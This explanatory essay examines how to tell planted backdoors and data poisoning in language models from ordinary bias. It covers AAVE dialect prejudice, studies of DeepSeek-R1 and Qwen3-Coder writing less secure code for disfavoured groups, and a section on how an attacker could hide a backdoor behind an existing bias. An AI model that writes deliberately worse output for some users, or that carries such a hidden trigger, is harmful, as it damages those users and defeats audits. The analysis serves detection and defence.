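*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King, *Nature*, 2024) found that dialect itself triggered prejudice in language models. The study showed models, including GPT-4, texts in AAVE and in Standard English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. The models associated AAVE with more negative traits, matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. The newer models still described Black people favourably when asked about them directly, because training on human feedback had reduced open prejudice but not the covert prejudice triggered by dialect.

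These stereotypes overlap with the ones Abbas and colleagues planted, so an auditor who found a chatbot treating AAVE speakers as lazy couldn't tell from the stereotype alone whether someone had planted it.

Later models still react to dialect, though not all to the same degree. Wu et al. and Tonneau et al. both found in 2026 that switching to AAVE could change a model's answers, but the original Qwen2.5 model in the LessWrong experiment scored almost the same in both dialects. These tests measured different things, so they don't show whether the covert stereotypes have weakened. They suggest that an auditor needs a baseline for the particular model, because without one the auditor could attribute almost any gap to the usual bias against AAVE.

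### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

A more political case comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It combined each task with 121 versions of a system prompt, most of which described who the code was for, and sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model then judged whether the code was secure.

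With no description of the customer, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the original rate. The increase of "up to 50%" that CrowdStrike reports is also relative to the original rate.

Some of that increase may have nothing to do with Tibet. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, a September 2025 Tom's Hardware article on CrowdStrike's tests, gives a flaw rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems in general. If the two sets of figures are comparable, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 percentage points.

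Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects CrowdStrike of picking an especially bad result, because it reports a rate for one very specific scenario. This worry is reasonable. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers, so the reported 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also came from 250 independent answers, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 versions to compare, we would expect three or four such differences by chance.

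CrowdStrike also found that code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs or Tibet. A pattern across several groups would be harder to attribute to chance, but the company doesn't publish the rates.

The trigger in these tests was the name of a group or place, and the prompts did not imitate how Tibetans or Uyghurs write. The case therefore provides little evidence about dialect triggers, but it shows how hard it can be to establish why a model treats a group badly.

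CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad. The insecure code would then be a case of emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause.

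Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes other explanations from the Washington Post's story. DeepSeek might be sabotaging the code on government orders, or the model might have learned from poor code written in regions such as Tibet. The story adds that someone could have intentionally tampered with that code, in which case DeepSeek might itself be a victim of data poisoning.

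FDD (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, draws a more alarming conclusion from the same tests, treating them as a sign of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". DeepSeek had not answered the Washington Post's request for comment when Tom's Hardware published its article.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes an attempt to repeat the tests with two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. It found no noticeable difference. But with 100 answers per condition, the test would detect a difference between true rates of 19% and 27.2% only about 28% of the time. Without any trigger, about 85% of answers already contained vulnerable code, which left little room for an increase and suggests that the two teams were measuring different things.

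### Newer coding models

In *What's in America's Code?* (2026), Booz Allen, a US government contractor, tested four newer Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 with similar prompts. When it stated in the system prompt that the code was for a US federal agency, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 5% and 20%, Kimi K2.5's stayed the same, and Claude's fell by 18%.

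The models refused so many requests that Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs. It also gives no vulnerability rate for Tibet, so its test does not directly replicate CrowdStrike's result. The company says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally.

The studies found gaps in different directions. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek wrote its most secure code for American clients in CrowdStrike's tests, whereas Qwen3-Coder did worse for the US government in Booz Allen's. The models and prompts were different, but a single policy of sabotaging American software would not explain both results.

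Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports that Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write a hackable app for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. The attack success rates were 70% for the American contractor's apps and 59% for the Chinese contractor's, according to 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*. The security company Hirundo tried to remove the cause by modifying the model to eliminate what it calls "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) alignment", and the gap disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the modified model produced working apps as often as the original.

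If the result holds up, it suggests that the gap depended on political training rather than, for example, a shortage of good American code. It wouldn't show that Alibaba intended the gap, because the same modification could remove a deliberate or an accidental effect. Hirundo has an interest in the result, since it publishes the modified model. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team as of November 1.

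### Evidence of the cause

Investigators usually need more than the model's answers to learn why a gap exists. The table lists signs that could point to a planted backdoor, with an innocent explanation for each.

| Evidence | Who can usually check it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious records in the training data | The developer, or anyone if the data is public | The web contains plenty of racist text |
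| A sudden change between checkpoints | The developer; outsiders can compare released versions | A new stage of safety training |
| A fixed payload | Anyone who can use the model | A stock refusal |
| A sharp boundary around one variety | Anyone with good prompts in similar varieties | Two ordinary biases that reinforce each other |
| A gap that closes after retraining without suspect data | The developer | A careless contributor |

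Training records are most useful when they show who supplied each example. If one account uploaded nothing but 200 AAVE questions with insulting answers, the developer would have a strong lead. The same insults scattered across thousands of old forum posts would look like ordinary web text.

Preference data can also provide evidence. Suppose 50 annotators each compare 1,000 pairs of answers, including 40 to questions written in AAVE, and most of them choose the worse answer about 10% of the time. An annotator who does so for 30 of the 40 AAVE questions, but for only 10% of the others, is probably not just careless. However, that person might be prejudiced without intending to plant a backdoor.

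A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. A developer can see when a gap appeared by running the same matched pairs on every checkpoint. If the gap jumped immediately after the model trained on a contributed dataset, that dataset would be the obvious suspect. But poison spread evenly through the pretraining data might widen the gap gradually.

Outsiders can sometimes make a rougher comparison. DeepSeek has published the base model it used to train R1, so researchers could test whether that model also writes worse code for Tibet. If it didn't, they could look for the cause in R1's later training. A fair comparison might be difficult, though, because base models follow instructions less reliably.

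A fixed payload can be strong evidence of a planted backdoor. The German backdoor in *BadLingual* produced the same kind of hostile sentence for nearly every German question, which ordinary bias would be very unlikely to do. Varied wording doesn't show that a model is clean, though, because an attacker can vary the payload, as Abbas and colleagues did. Refusals are more ambiguous. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, and sometimes planned the code in detail before replying with a stock apology. CrowdStrike concludes that this behaviour is in the model's weights, but it could come from training to comply with Chinese law rather than from a planted backdoor.

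A sharp boundary around the affected group is only limited evidence of a planted backdoor. A gap that affected AAVE but not Southern English or casual writing would look suspicious, because a model that does badly on AAVE from having seen too little of it should probably also struggle with similar varieties. But Claude 3 Opus, which had no known attacker, refused far more often only for users who were both foreign and less educated. Planted backdoors can also have very blurred boundaries; for example, the legal-prose backdoor in LLaMA-3.1 affected 73.5% of ordinary support tickets.

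Retraining is the best test of whether particular data caused the gap. The developer would train one version of the model without the suspect records and another without as many randomly chosen records in the same dialect. Each version would need several runs, since results can vary by chance. If the gap closed only when the suspect records were missing, they were very likely the cause. This is practical for a small fine-tuning set but could take an enormous amount of compute for pretraining. Outsiders who have the weights but not the data can only modify the model, as Hirundo did.

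Even a successful retraining test doesn't establish intent. A contributor might have used a biased chatbot to write the answers and never read them. To show intent, investigators would need evidence about the people involved, such as payments, messages discussing the plan, or a script that paired insulting answers only with AAVE questions.

### Hiding behind an existing bias

An attacker could make a backdoor harder to tell from ordinary bias by targeting a group that already gets worse answers and making those answers slightly worse. The payload might be more refusals, a more condescending tone or a few more errors, all of which the developer has seen before.

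Suppose a clean model gives harmful answers to 5% of AAVE questions and 1% of Standard English ones, and an attack raises the AAVE rate to 8%, widening the gap from four points to seven. At 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, detecting that rise takes about 1,060 AAVE prompts for each version of the model, compared with 285 for a rise from 1% to 5%. The developer also needs a clean version to test against, which may not exist if the attacker poisoned the pretraining data.

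An attacker who stays hidden this way does less harm, because only three more AAVE questions in every 100 get a harmful answer. But on a service that receives a million AAVE messages a day, that would still be 30,000 more harmful answers a day.

### Whether intent matters

One view is that developers should concentrate on closing the gap in answer quality between groups, because a tenant who loses a home through bad legal advice is no better off if the chatbot's bias was accidental. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the DeepSeek case as an incident because of the harm, while describing the exact intent as speculative. The bias checks in Article 10 of the EU's AI Act also apply whether or not anyone caused the bias on purpose. Waiting for proof of intent, which might never come, could leave people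 receiving bad answers for months.

Intent matters more when the developer decides what to do after the first repair. If ordinary bias caused the gap and adding thousands of good AAVE examples closes it, it will probably stay closed until the training changes again. But an attacker who still has access can add more poisoned examples, move to another dialect or choose a payload that the last audit didn't measure. The developer would have to cut off the attacker's access, check everything else the attacker supplied and warn other users of the same dataset.

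Intent can also affect who is liable. Someone who deliberately poisoned a dataset could face criminal charges or a claim for damages, depending on the country. The developer might still be responsible for failing to test the model, but proving that requires different evidence from proving sabotage.

Governments and companies can decide not to use a model without settling whether its flaws were planted. Booz Allen recommends banning Chinese models from US government work and critical infrastructure, though it has no proof of intentional flaws, and the United States has already banned DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that China objected to that ban. A buyer may reasonably avoid a model because its code is less secure, but that alone is not enough to accuse its developer of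 sabotage.

A biased model harms users whether or not someone planted the bias, so intent seems irrelevant to how urgently it needs repair. Before retraining, though, the developer should save the affected checkpoint, the training data and the records of who supplied it. Without them, nobody may be able to find out whether an attacker was involved or what else they changed.
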